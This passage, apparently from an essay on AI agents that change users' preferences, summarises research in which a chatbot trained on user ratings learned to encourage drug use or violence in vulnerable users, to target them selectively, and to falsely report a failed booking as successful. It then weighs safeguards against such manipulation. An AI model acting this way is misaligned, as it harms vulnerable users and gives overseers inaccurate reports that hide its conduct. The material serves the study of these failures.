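Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how training can produce this behaviour. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some rated it highly when it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds. In another, an assistant that had failed to book a ticket learned to say that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

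The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information, encouraged their harmful behaviour, and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A company that monitors average approval could easily miss this. Suppose 60% of patients approve of an honest chatbot, and flattery would raise approval to 90% among the vulnerable 2%. If the chatbot flatters only those patients, its average approval is $0.98 \times 60 + 0.02 \times 90 = 60.6\%$. The company sees a rise of 0.6 percentage points, which looks like a slight improvement.

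The researchers designed the experiment's simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the ratings came within one or two turns. Real patients asked a year later might regret what the chatbot had encouraged. Waiting that long would expose flattery whose appeal wears off, but it would also give the agent a year to make the patient dependent on it. Williams and colleagues argue that imperfect feedback, not their training method, is the root cause of the manipulation, so they expect stronger methods to make the manipulation more effective.

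Unambiguous desirability is less open to this objection. Each version of the user has a veto, so converted Bob's enthusiasm can't override the original Bob's horror. The drawback is that the agent often does nothing.

### Safeguards for the endorsement

Designers could judge the process of influence and ignore the user's later approval. Elsa's gratitude would then not count, because the cult drugged her. But someone has to recognise bad processes, and an agent under pressure to persuade may find methods nobody has listed. For example, the shopping assistant could describe the coffee machine accurately but never mention that a £60 model makes the same coffee. Ammann's test is also hard to apply to a user who doesn't want to stop, because if they never try to leave, there is little evidence that they are free to.

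If an agent must get a user's endorsement before influencing them, it can't use that influence to produce the endorsement. This works best for a single, well-defined change, such as learning to like mushrooms. In a long relationship, the person who consents to the tenth change has already been changed by the previous nine. In a thought experiment from discussions of Ammann's work, taking a pill earns a person $1 million and makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could similarly change users' meta-preferences first, so that its later changes would count as legitimate, but they don't know how easy this would be.

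Designers could avoid that by asking only at the start. Users would then decide when they know least about what the change is like, and anyone who arrives with harmful preferences, such as converted Bob, could lock them in.

The remaining option is to have someone else judge the influence. Williams and colleagues tried a version of this, using other language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. Mixing in safety training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Human judges such as teachers or clinicians might notice more, but if their verdict affects the agent's score, the agent may have an incentive to influence them. Human judges may also overrule users who know what they want. A fitness expert would probably side with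 energised Diana, even if tired Diana had good reasons to want to be left alone.

Developers could also ask users for their verdict and keep the answers out of training. The agent would then gain nothing directly from producing approval, so the answers would be more trustworthy evidence. This protection fails if the answers affect which versions a company keeps. A company that repeatedly releases the versions with the highest approval and drops the rest is selecting for systems that produce approval, much as population-based training selected for recommenders that changed their users.
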